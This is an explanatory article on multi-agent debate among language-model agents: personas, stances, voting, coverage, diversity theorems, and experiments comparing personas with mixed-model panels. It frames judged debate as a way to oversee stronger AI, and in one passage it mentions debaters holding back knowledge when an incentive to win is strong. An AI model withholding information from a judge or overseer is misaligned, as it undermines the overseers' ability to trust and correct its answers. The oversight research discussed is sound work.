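# Multi-agent debate with assigned viewpoints: diversity, coverage and the risk of collusion

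## What is a debate between AI agents with assigned viewpoints?

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's arguments and arrive at a joint result. Each agent is a running instance of a language model with its own prompt, or written instructions. Agents running on the same model can still give different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random and because their prompts can differ. Designers often use the prompts to assign different viewpoints, so that one agent argues as a shopkeeper and another as a traffic planner, or one defends "yes" and another "no". They hope the group will find more of the possible answers, facts and objections than one agent would, and that argument will eliminate the bad ones before the group settles on a result.

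The word "debate" covers two formats. In peer debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and revise. Their final answers are then put to a vote or summarized to give the result. In judged debate, the agents argue for opposing answers, and a human or another model decides between them. According to Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, peer debate is meant to improve the answer itself, while judged debate is meant to help a judge assess answers that the judge could not produce or check alone.

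### A peer debate, step by step

Suppose a city council wants advice on whether to close its main street to cars. A short program starts three agents on the same model and gives each a persona (a character or profession to adopt). One plays a shopkeeper, another a transport planner, and the third a resident who uses a wheelchair.

In the first round, every agent answers alone. The shopkeeper agent answers no, because customers with heavy purchases come by car and suppliers unload at the front door. The planner agent answers yes, since buses would run faster and more people would walk past the shops. The resident agent answers no, because the only step-free parking in the centre is on that street. If the program counted votes now, the result would be two to one against closing.

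The program copies the other two agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for a revision. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), the prompt for this step listed the other agents' solutions and ended with "can you give an updated response". The agents share no memory, so each one knows only what the program has pasted in about the others.

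In the second round, the planner agent still answers yes but adds a delivery window before ten in the morning. The resident agent changes to yes, on condition that the permit bays stay open. The shopkeeper agent still answers no. The program could run further rounds or stop here and take a majority vote, which yes would now win by two to one.

The vote records only "yes" and drops both conditions, so a council that wanted them would need a summary of the last answers instead. The tally also doesn't show why the resident agent changed its answer. The agent may have found a condition that met its objection, or it may have given way merely because another agent disagreed.

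*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate procedure in three equations, given here in slightly simpler notation. Agent $i$ first responds to the question $q$ with $x_i^1 = S_i(q)$. In each later round it produces $x_i^{t+1} = U_i(q, x_i^t, X_{-i}^t)$, where $X_{-i}^t$ is the other agents' responses in round $t$. After the last round $T$, an aggregation rule $A$ turns the final responses into the group's answer, $\hat{y} = A(X^T)$. The subscript $i$ on $S$ and $U$ allows for assigned viewpoints. Without it, every agent would run the same procedure, and the agents would differ only by chance.

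### The same question before a judge

A judged debate about closing the main street has two agents and a judge. One agent receives the stance "yes", a position it must defend, and the other receives the stance "no". The yes agent begins by arguing that the closure would bring faster buses and busier pavements. The no agent replies that it would remove the only step-free parking. The yes agent answers that the city can keep permit bays at both ends of the street, and the no agent objects that the pharmacy is 400 metres from the nearer end. The judge, who may be a council member or another model, reads the exchange and decides which side won. Neither debater has a vote, and a debater that adopted the other side's view would lose.

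*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. An agent that switched its proposal to Hawaii halfway through would lose.

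In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Michael and colleagues (2023) assigned the answers instead in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. This matters for a question like whether to close the main street, because two agents with the same underlying model might both favour closure if left to choose.

### Where the two formats come from

Judged debate, the older format, was first proposed as a training method. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, so they proposed training agents to win debates before human judges. The dialogue models of 2018 were too weak for that, so their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents revealed single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Researchers still pursue the idea, and in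 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge is either a human or a model weaker than the debaters. Experiments have given mixed results on whether debate favours the truth.

Peer debate arrived five years later, with the first widely used chatbots. Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, were inspired by *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky's book about how intelligence arises from many simple parts. They had copies of ChatGPT solve arithmetic and school mathematics problems, choose chess moves and write short biographies of computer scientists. Most debates had three agents and two rounds. In nearly all of them, the researchers gave every copy the same prompt, so the agents' views differed only by chance. In a side experiment, the agents played a professor, a doctor and a mathematician.

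In the same month, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) assigned opposing sides to the debaters in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They had observed that a model reflecting on its own answer tends to stick to it, even when it is wrong, and named this "degeneration of thought". Their system had an affirmative debater, a negative debater instructed to disagree, and a judge that could end the debate early or, once the rounds ran out, extract an answer from the transcript. One of their problems was to find how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. A single model answered three and, on reflection, confirmed it. In the debate, one side objected that the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, which gives the correct answer of four.

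This system has two sides and a judge, so it looks like a judged debate. But Qian groups it with the work of Du and colleagues because its purpose is to produce a better answer, not to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system.

### Ways to make the agents differ

The field grew quickly after 2023. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, July 2026) reviews 141 studies that describe 151 distinct systems. The agents have distinct personas in 53.6% of the systems and all share one in 44.4%. "Persona" here covers an agent's background, personality and stance. Only 46.4% of the systems specify personas, either by hand (28.5%) or by having a model generate them for the task (17.9%), so the 53.6% probably includes systems whose agents differ by something looser than a written character, such as their function in the debate.

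A persona in the narrow sense is the simplest way to assign a viewpoint. For the main street, the prompt might begin "You are a shopkeeper on this street." Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, wrote 100 such characters, from a meticulous analyst to a Zen master who speaks in riddles. A persona suggests what an agent should care about but leaves its answer open, whereas a stance fixes the answer, as in "Argue that the street should stay open to cars." Liang and colleagues used a similarly short prompt for their first debater, "You are affirmative side. Please express your viewpoints." Motger and colleagues consider stance a more mature way to control agents than personality because it makes disagreement explicit, though it can impose a conflict the task does not call for.

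Designers can also vary the agents' reasoning method instead of their character or position. They might instruct one agent, "List everyone the closure affects before you answer", and another, "Assume the closure has failed after a year, and explain why." Motger and colleagues describe a system that combines personas with different reasoning strategies, because its designers found that personas alone may not produce different reasoning.

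Private information gives each agent different facts, whereas personas, stances and reasoning methods only change what an agent does with the knowledge it already has. One agent sees the traffic counts, another the shops' sales figures, and a third the complaints about access. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines private information with stance, so that each agent consists of a model, a subset of the facts about an issue, and a prior position of yes or no. In *CollabSim* (2026), agents choose the best candidate for a post from partial files, voting once before the discussion and once after it. One prompt warns that others "may possess information that is unavailable to you". *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that repeatedly questioning one agent cannot assemble clues that are spread over several.

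The remaining differences are technical. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the sampling temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Ferreira and colleagues gave their agents temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, so a main-street panel might run one agent at 0.5 and another at 0.8. The most thorough change is to run the agents on different models. One of Qian's committees consists of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Mixed panels are less common, as Motger and colleagues found debates among copies of one model in 81.5% of the systems and among different models in 27.8%. The shares overlap because some studies tried both.

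Despite this variety, researchers seldom test diversity as a separate variable, which is one of the survey's main criticisms. Designers usually assign roles, stances or expertise by hand and then evaluate the system as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which differences improved the debate. The survey's search ended in July 2025, and later experiments, such as that of Ferreira and colleagues, do vary persona, temperature and model separately.

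### Votes, samples and budgets

A debate takes more computation than a single answer, so for a fair comparison, experimenters usually test it against a majority vote without discussion. Voting is also the most common way to end a debate. Motger and colleagues find it in 46.4% of the 97 systems that formally define how the group reaches its result.

A vote does not require several differently instructed agents. In self-consistency, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), one model reasons its way to an answer to the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The program then discards the reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer. For $m$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it selects the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, the number of samples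 that ended in $a$. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. They reasoned that many routes lead to a correct answer, while mistakes are less likely to coincide.

The method works only if a program can count the answers. A program can easily count forty "yes" or "no" verdicts on the main street, but to count forty different plans for the street, somebody must first decide which plans amount to the same thing.

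Comparing debate with self-consistency is informative only if both methods can generate the same number of answers or use the same amount of text. Three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers. If the group beats one agent that answered once, the gain may come from the discussion or from having nine attempts. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared each debate of this size with a vote over nine independent samples, and used 15 and 21 samples for teams of five and seven agents.

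In those experiments, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as sampling (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write), even though both methods produced the same number of answers and almost the same amount of text. Debate used more because each agent has to read its peers' answers again in every round.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, count that reading against the debaters. Each agent has a window of $W$ tokens for everything it reads and writes. The question takes $q$ tokens, fixed overhead takes $c$, and each message from a peer takes about $m$. With $n$ agents, the room left for reasoning is

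$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c.$$

If an agent has a context window of 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200, overhead takes 100 and each peer's message takes 500, then an agent that reads no peers has 3,700 tokens left for reasoning. In a group of three it has 2,700, and in a group of eight it has only 200, which may not be enough to reach an answer. Matching budgets by tokens therefore puts debate at a greater disadvantage than matching them by number of answers, and two experiments that both report a "matched budget" may have tested debate under very different conditions.

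### Many possibilities or one answer

Accuracy after a vote measures how well a group settles on one answer. People also turn to several viewpoints to find possibilities they would otherwise have missed. Coverage measures how much of the range of possible answers the group reaches. On a question with a right answer, coverage is the chance that at least one agent proposes it. On an open question, it is the share of relevant facts and positions that the group raises.

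A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If one agent in nine finds the right answer and the other eight agree on a wrong one, the group has covered the right answer but votes it down. If all nine agents give the same reasons for the same verdict, the vote is clear, but eight of them have added nothing to the search.

Revision can bring the agents closer together and make the vote easier, but each objection that an agent gives up may also disappear from its final answer. In the main street example, the resident agent dropping its opposition in the second round helps a council that needs a recommendation by Friday, but a council preparing for a public hearing would rather keep the original objection in full, alongside the shopkeeper's. Judged debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, leans further towards settling the question, because they wanted debates short enough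 for a human to judge and deliberately left out every argument that did not bear on the line in dispute.

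## Why should several viewpoints cover more of a question than one?

A group of agents covers more of a question than one agent does if its members make mistakes on different occasions. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options. Each is right 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. All five are wrong with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%, so at least one is right about 92% of the time. For $n$ independent agents that are each right with probability $p$, coverage, the probability that at least one is right, is $1-(1-p)^n$.

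A majority vote among the same five agents does far worse. It needs at least three right answers, which occur with probability

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32.$$

The vote is therefore right 32% of the time, less often than a single agent. Voting strengthens whichever answer the agents tend to give, so it helps only when each agent is right more than half the time. If each were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 68% of the time.

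### Agents that fail together

Now suppose that on half the questions one agent answers and the other four copy it. On those questions, five agents cover only 40%, the same as one agent. On the other half coverage is still 92%, so overall it falls to 66%. Even with a thousand agents it would stop at 70%, because coverage on the copied half would stay at 40%. Three fully independent agents would do better, reaching 78%.

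Agents can fail together without reading each other's answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 40%. Five samples from this model will almost always include a right answer on the first half and never on the second, so they cover only about 50% of the questions. Although the samples are drawn independently, their errors are correlated across the full set of questions because every sample fails on the same half.

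Copying has a less predictable effect on a vote than on coverage. When five agents that are each right 40% of the time copy one another on half the questions, the majority's accuracy rises from 32% to 36%, because on those questions the group is as accurate as a single agent, while a majority of independent agents would be less accurate. When the agents are each right 60% of the time, the same copying lowers the majority's accuracy from 68% to 64%.

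### Choosing among the proposals

Coverage of 92% is of little use if nobody can tell which proposal is right. On a yes-or-no question, a designer can get 100% coverage by telling one agent to defend each answer. Neither agent needs to know anything about the question, so coverage alone would not help a council decide whether to close its main street.

The five agents that are each right 40% of the time disagree on 91% of the questions. If the program settled every disagreement by flipping a coin, the group would be right 47% of the time, which is better than the majority vote. A judge that picked the right side in 80% of the disagreements would bring the group to 74%. A judge that never erred would bring it to 92%, which is the group's coverage and the most the group can achieve by selecting one of its members' answers.

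How close a group can come to the ceiling depends on the task. A programming problem may come with tests that a computer can run on every proposal, whereas a plan for a street does not. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007), an article about diversity in companies, gives the example of engineers trying to reduce a car's fuel use. An engineer who thinks about the weight of the parts will probably find good ideas, while one who thinks about their colour probably won't. A company that encourages different perspectives therefore also needs a way to identify the useful ones.

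### Averaging instead of choosing

If the answers are numbers, the group can average them instead of picking one. Suppose closing the main street would raise the number of visitors by 10%. The shopkeeper agent forecasts 2%, the resident agent 8% and the planner agent 17%. Their average is 9%, which is closer to the truth than any of the three forecasts.

An identity that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem explains why. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the forecasts and $c$ their average. Then

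$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2.$$

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the second, the diversity, measures how far the forecasts spread around their average. In the example, the individual squared errors are 64, 4 and 49, which average 39. The diversity is 38, which leaves a group squared error of 1. Since diversity can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error.

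Page applied the identity to seven published forecasts of the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns choosing new players. The forecasters' average squared error was 137.3 and the diversity of their forecasts was 102.9, so the squared error of their averaged forecast was 34.4. The best single forecaster had an error of 75. A group's averaged forecast does not always beat its best member, but its squared error can't be higher than the members' average.

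Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as accuracy. The two terms carry equal weight in the equation, but a designer cannot raise one and hold the other still, as Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out. Both depend on the same forecasts. If the planner agent becomes much more optimistic and forecasts 29%, the diversity more than triples, but the average individual error rises by even more and the group does worse:

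| Forecasts (truth: 10) | Average forecast | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 17 | 9 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 29 | 13 | 143 | 134 | 9 |

Krogh and Vedelsby proved the identity in 1994, before Page named it, for ensembles, which are sets of trained models whose outputs a program combines. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write that people often wrongly cite it to explain why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared errors and a plain average. They derive similar equations for several other measures of error, but not for answers that are either right or wrong. For those answers, the effect of disagreement depends on what the right answer is. The copying example fits this, since the same loss of diversity helped the vote of the weaker agents and hurt that of the stronger ones.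 Wood and colleagues therefore advise designers to manage diversity as a trade-off instead of maximising it.

### Getting stuck in different places

In a debate, one agent can build on another's work, as when the planner agent adds a delivery window to meet the shopkeeper's objection. Voting and averaging don't allow this. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give the best-known argument that such a group benefits from diversity. In their model, an agent improves a solution until it can find nothing better, and the next agent continues from there. The group stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

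A small example from Romaniega can be retold with four drafts of a street plan, A, B, C and D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The first agent can turn A into B and C into D. The second can only turn B into C, and the third can only turn A into B. Averaged over the four possible starting drafts, the first agent ends with 75 points and the other two with about 69 each. But the first agent gets stuck at B, and so would any number of copies of it. Together, the first and second agents always reach D, because the second can turn B into C and the first can then turn C into D.

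Hong and Page's theorem compares a group that is drawn at random from a pool of agents with an equally large group of the best individual performers. It requires four conditions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every other solution, some agent in the pool can find an improvement.
- A single agent has the highest average score.

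Under these conditions, with probability one, there are group sizes at which the random group does better than the group of best performers. As the random group grows, it eventually contains an agent that can make progress at every place where the others get stuck, so it finds the best solution. The pool of agents is drawn with repeats allowed, so if the pool is large enough, its best performers are all copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails.

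Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved ahead by one of them whenever this led to a higher value. Working in turn, the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, and ten randomly chosen agents reached 94.53. The best agents tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck at the same points. With twenty agents per group, the random group's lead shrank from about two points to one, because the larger group of top performers was more varied.

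### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose the pool has six agents and each throw of a die selects one. Fifty throws will almost certainly select every agent at least once, so the "random" group contains the whole pool, which by assumption always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will select the best agent more than fifty times, so the group of the fifty best consists of fifty copies of it. By assumption even the best agent sometimes fails, and fifty copies do no better than one, so the random group wins.

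Thompson also found that the theorem's proof fails if two solutions have the same value, because an agent can then swap one for the other without improving anything. In The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page replied that he and Hong had assumed that no two solutions tie but had left this out of their sketch of the proof. He agreed that the theorem's conditions were strong, and wrote that diversity wins under some conditions and loses under others. By his account, the extreme result was meant to show whether a random group could ever be better, and the simulation suggested that it often is, even where the theorem's conditions do not hold.

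The simulation has held up better than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with groups of nine on 1,000 random arrangements of values, which they call landscapes. The random group won 97.6% of the time. Thompson had also reproduced the result but credited it to randomness, because groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random group. But Thompson used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares the agents' steps position by position. An agent with steps 5, 6 and 9 counts as entirely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both try the same three distances. A group can therefore get the highest possible score while leaving many distances untried. Grim and colleagues report that some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

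Grim and colleagues also question whether the best agents in the simulation have "ability", and suggest calling them the luckiest agents instead. On a random landscape, a high value at one point gives no hint about the points nearby, and the agents that do best on one landscape do no better than others on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, some agents did well on one landscape after another, as experts would. Groups of these agents usually beat the more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

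Romaniega argues that the theorem needs an abler agent to step in where the others fall short, not diversity as such, and offers as evidence that no group without the best agent can outperform it in the four-draft example. This is wrong, because the second and third agents together can turn A into B and B into C, and average 81 points against the best agent's 75. Two weaker agents can beat a stronger one if they get stuck in different places, and this part of Hong and Page's argument still holds despite the criticism. A designer can't tell from it how often real agents complement each other like this.

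Two of the theorem's assumptions look different when the agents are language models. Thompson objected that an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and noted that algorithms, unlike people, can duplicate each other exactly. A program can easily start fifty copies of the best agent, but the copies will not all give the same answer, which is why self-consistency works. A team of copies is therefore harder to beat than the one in the theorem.

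The other assumption is that every agent can tell when a solution has improved and that all of them agree on it. The group then has no trouble choosing among proposals, because it adopts a better solution as soon as one agent finds it. The shopkeeper and planner agents have no such common scale, and either might replace a good draft with a worse one. Romaniega shows why this assumption matters with a rival theorem, in which one member of the diverse group makes a single solution worse. The group can then end in disagreement without reaching the best solution, and a less diverse group that never makes mistakes does better. This theorem builds its conclusion into its assumptions as much as the original does, but it is more realistic to assume that agents in a debate sometimes make an answer worse.

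### Pooling what two models know

Hong and Page's agents all have access to the same values and differ only in how they search. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) considers the opposite case, in which two models search perfectly but have different knowledge. Young asks how much debate between them can improve on the answer the better model could reach alone.

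In this geometric setup, each possible answer is a point in a space of many dimensions, and a model's knowledge determines the directions in which it can construct answers. An arrow $w$ of length 1 represents what the judge is looking for, and an answer scores higher the further it extends along $w$. If part of $w$ lies outside the directions available to a model, its answers can't gain that part of the score.

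Let $K$ be the length of the part of $w$ that lies within the better model's directions. This is also the highest score that the better model can reach alone. The second model may add new directions. Let $\eta$ (eta) be the length of the part of $w$ that lies in these new directions, measured at right angles to everything the first model covers. It represents the useful knowledge that only the second model has. Because the two parts meet at a right angle, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of their combination, and the best pooled score is $\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}$. The gain from debate is therefore

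$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2+\eta^2} - K.$$

If $K = 0.6$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the pooled score is $\sqrt{0.37} \approx 0.608$ and the gain is only 0.008. If $\eta = 0.6$, the pooled score is $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$ and the gain is 0.25. Six times as much private knowledge makes the gain thirty times as large. For small $\eta$ the gain is roughly $\eta^2/2K$, so two models that know nearly the same things gain almost nothing from each other. Since $w$ has length 1, the pooled score can't exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.6 alone can gain at most 0.4.

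Young extends the formula to larger groups, where each new model contributes only the knowledge the others lack. Suppose the first model again scores 0.6 and each new model brings private knowledge of 0.4. The first new model raises the score by 0.12, the second by 0.10, the third by 0.09 and the fourth by 0.08. The score is then 1, so a fifth cannot raise it further.

These figures depend on the strong assumption that the score is linear, so that strengths add up and one good quality can make up for the lack of another. Many real standards do not work this way. For example, a street plan that blocks fire engines is unacceptable however good it is for the shops. The formula also assumes that the judge scores every answer correctly and that the debate brings out everything both models know. But debaters may hold back, and Young shows that a strong enough incentive to win can stop them from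 pooling their knowledge at all. The formula therefore gives the most that debate could add, and a designer should expect less.

### What this implies for personas

Under Young's assumptions, two models with the same knowledge have $\eta = 0$ and gain nothing from debating. Young calls a debate between agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the degenerate case, and cites evidence that the errors of leading models are becoming more correlated. Young does not discuss personas, but the formula suggests that one model told to be a shopkeeper, a planner and a wheelchair user could reach no better answer through debate than it could alone, because the personas give it no new knowledge.

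That comparison assumes the best answer the model could give, and its first answer is often worse. Hong and Page's argument applies to this shortfall, because the agents in their argument gain from searching differently, not from knowing more. Again by inference, a persona could help if it leads the model to mention something it knows but would otherwise have left out. Asked neutrally about closing the main street, a model might write about buses and shop sales and never mention step-free parking, although it knows that some people depend on it. A wheelchair-user persona makes the model more likely to mention it. But a persona can't supply facts the model lacks, such as the pharmacy being 400 metres from the nearest permit bay, so someone has to put those in the prompt.

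Personas can also make individual agents less accurate, and whether that is acceptable depends on how the group reaches its answer. In the example where five agents are each right 40% of the time and copy one another on half the questions, the group covers 66% of the questions and its majority vote is right on 36%. If personas made the agents' errors fully independent but lowered each agent's accuracy to 30%, coverage would rise to 83%, but the majority vote would be right on only 16%.

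## Which kinds of assigned difference widen the range of answers?

Most experiments on assigned differences measure how often a group's final answer is right, and few measure coverage, so their results need careful reading.

Ferreira and colleagues varied personas, temperature and models separately in more than 5,500 runs. They used 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The models did arithmetic, solved school maths problems, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and common sense, and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. A separate panel of models checked the biographies against reference articles. In the basic set-up, three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was self-consistency with nine samples from the same model.

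| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples | Debate with varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the 23 models. For biographies, they are the percentage of checkable claims that the reference article supported. The biography control pooled nine independent biographies instead of taking a vote.

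Debate clearly beat a single agent on school maths, academic questions and common sense. But taking a vote over nine samples did as well as debate on maths and academic questions, and better on common sense. Sampling also had a large lead on biographies, partly because the scoring pooled nine texts for sampling and only three for debate. On graduate-level science questions, debate led sampling by four points in a pilot with seven models. When Ferreira and colleagues tested all 23 models and gave each its full allowance of reasoning tokens, debate scored 54.3% and sampling 54.9%.

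They also found that debates can fail when transcripts fill the agents' context windows. This happened with five models, whose agents then returned empty final answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, this alone had put debate 1.84 points behind sampling. With larger windows, the gap was 0.06 points.

### Personas, from near-copies to opposites

To rank teams of personas by variety, Ferreira and colleagues gave each persona's description to the model and recorded the model's internal representation of it, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two personas with similarity $s$ have a variety score of $1-s^2$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. For three personas, the score is the determinant of the table of their similarities,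 and this score grows as the arrows spread apart.

For each model, the researchers scored all 19,600 possible trios from a list of 50 eccentric characters, among them a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a chess grandmaster and an infant who cannot yet speak. They then ran debates with eleven trios per model, from the most alike to the most varied.

The trios with the most similar personas did worst, losing 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on common sense compared with the same debate without personas. The most varied trios recovered part of the loss, including 2.9 points on academic questions. Personas therefore made these models less accurate, but variety among the personas was not the cause. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that adopting a persona uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. They think similar personas do the most damage because they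 push all three agents towards the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

The length of the descriptions explains under 9% of the variation in harm between personas. More capable models were harmed less. With the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, the varied trio even beat the nine-sample vote, by 87% to 83% on academic questions and 91% to 89% on common sense, though this result comes from one model and 100 questions per task.

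The most direct evidence on coverage comes from the first round, before the agents have read one another's answers. Agents with very different personas disagreed no more often than agents with nearly identical ones. The bureaucrat and the grandmaster may express their reasoning differently, but they don't seem to propose a wider range of answers. Every team in this comparison had personas, so it doesn't show whether agents with personas disagree more than agents without them. The questions also had only four or five options, which left little room for new proposals, so the result may not hold for an open-ended question like what to do with the main street.

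Varying the temperature had even less effect. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among samples that all had the same temperature with votes among samples whose temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The average difference was never more than 0.41 points and could easily have been due to chance.

### Different wording, same answer

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, used more conventional personas, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. They also measured how much the agents' written reasoning varied. Their measure, $K^*$, estimates how many separate sources of information a group contains. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between the agents' texts. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, then

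$$K^* = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j.$$

$K^*$ ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to the number of agents, when every pair of texts has a similarity of 0. For two texts with similarity $s$, the scaled eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Two agents with a text similarity of 0.9 therefore count as 1.22 sources instead of two.

Yang and colleagues built up the differences in four steps, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On ARC, a set of school science questions, majority votes gave these results:

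| Panel | $K^*$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.201 | 81.3 |
| One model, different personas | 1.349 | 81.5 |
| Different models, no personas | 1.245 | 83.8 |
| Different models and personas | 1.521 | 87.5 |

Personas increased the variety of the texts about three times as much as different models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for different models. An agent told to be a logician will write more like one, which $K^*$ registers, but it may still make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that $K^*$ measures how much texts differ in meaning, not whether those differences help with the task. A designer who judges a panel by how different its members sound may therefore overestimate how much the personas contribute.

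### Are different models better than different personas?

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, repeated the four steps with one group of small models and another of DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their personas describe ways of working, such as a "rigorous formalist" who defines every term and a "creative explorer". The table shows their results for ordinary peer debate, averaged over four tasks per group, next to the best average Yang and colleagues obtained with any team size.

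| Panel | Yang and colleagues, vote | Yang and colleagues, debate | Wu and colleagues, small models | Wu and colleagues, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 44.6 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0 | 66.1 | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5 | 71.3 | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 63.0 |

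In every column, mixing different models helped much more than adding personas to a single model. With the large models, mixing added 16 points and personas added four. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, three copies of Claude solved 16 problems, the copies with personas solved 18, and the mixed panel solved 26.

The comparison favours the mixed panels, however, because every single-model panel of large models in this test consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.2 is better at competition mathematics, adding it to the panel would raise the score even if the differences between the models contributed nothing. Wu and colleagues do not report panels made up only of GPT-5.4 or only of DeepSeek-V3.2, and their four-step test does not include a vote without discussion. Yang and colleagues compare their mixture with the average of the three single-model panels,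 so the mixture could also score higher just because it contains a model that is better than average.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared mixed panels with the best and worst single-model panels in three kinds of debate, each on text and on images. In ordinary peer debate on text questions, the worst single-model panel scored 63.6%, while the best one and the mixed panel both scored 72.9%. Across all six comparisons, the mixed panel beat the best single-model panel once, tied with it once and fell between the best and the worst four times, usually much closer to the best. A mixed panel therefore reduces the risk of a bad choice when a designer doesn't know which model suits a task. A designer who does know would probably do as well with several copies of the best model.

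In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, the strength of the members explained a team's accuracy better than the number of model families did. Teams of three strong models were right 93.7% of the time, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%.

They also separated the effect of mixing models from the effect of letting them debate. Each of 80 three-model teams debated for three rounds and was compared with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote on average, and 0.93 points lower when the experiment was repeated with new problems. The gap was largest, at 2.7 points, for teams with two copies of a stronger model and one weaker model, and it disappeared for five-agent teams with four different models. In one arrangement, where the extra agent was a copy of the weakest model, debate beat the vote by 2.8 points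 on academic questions.

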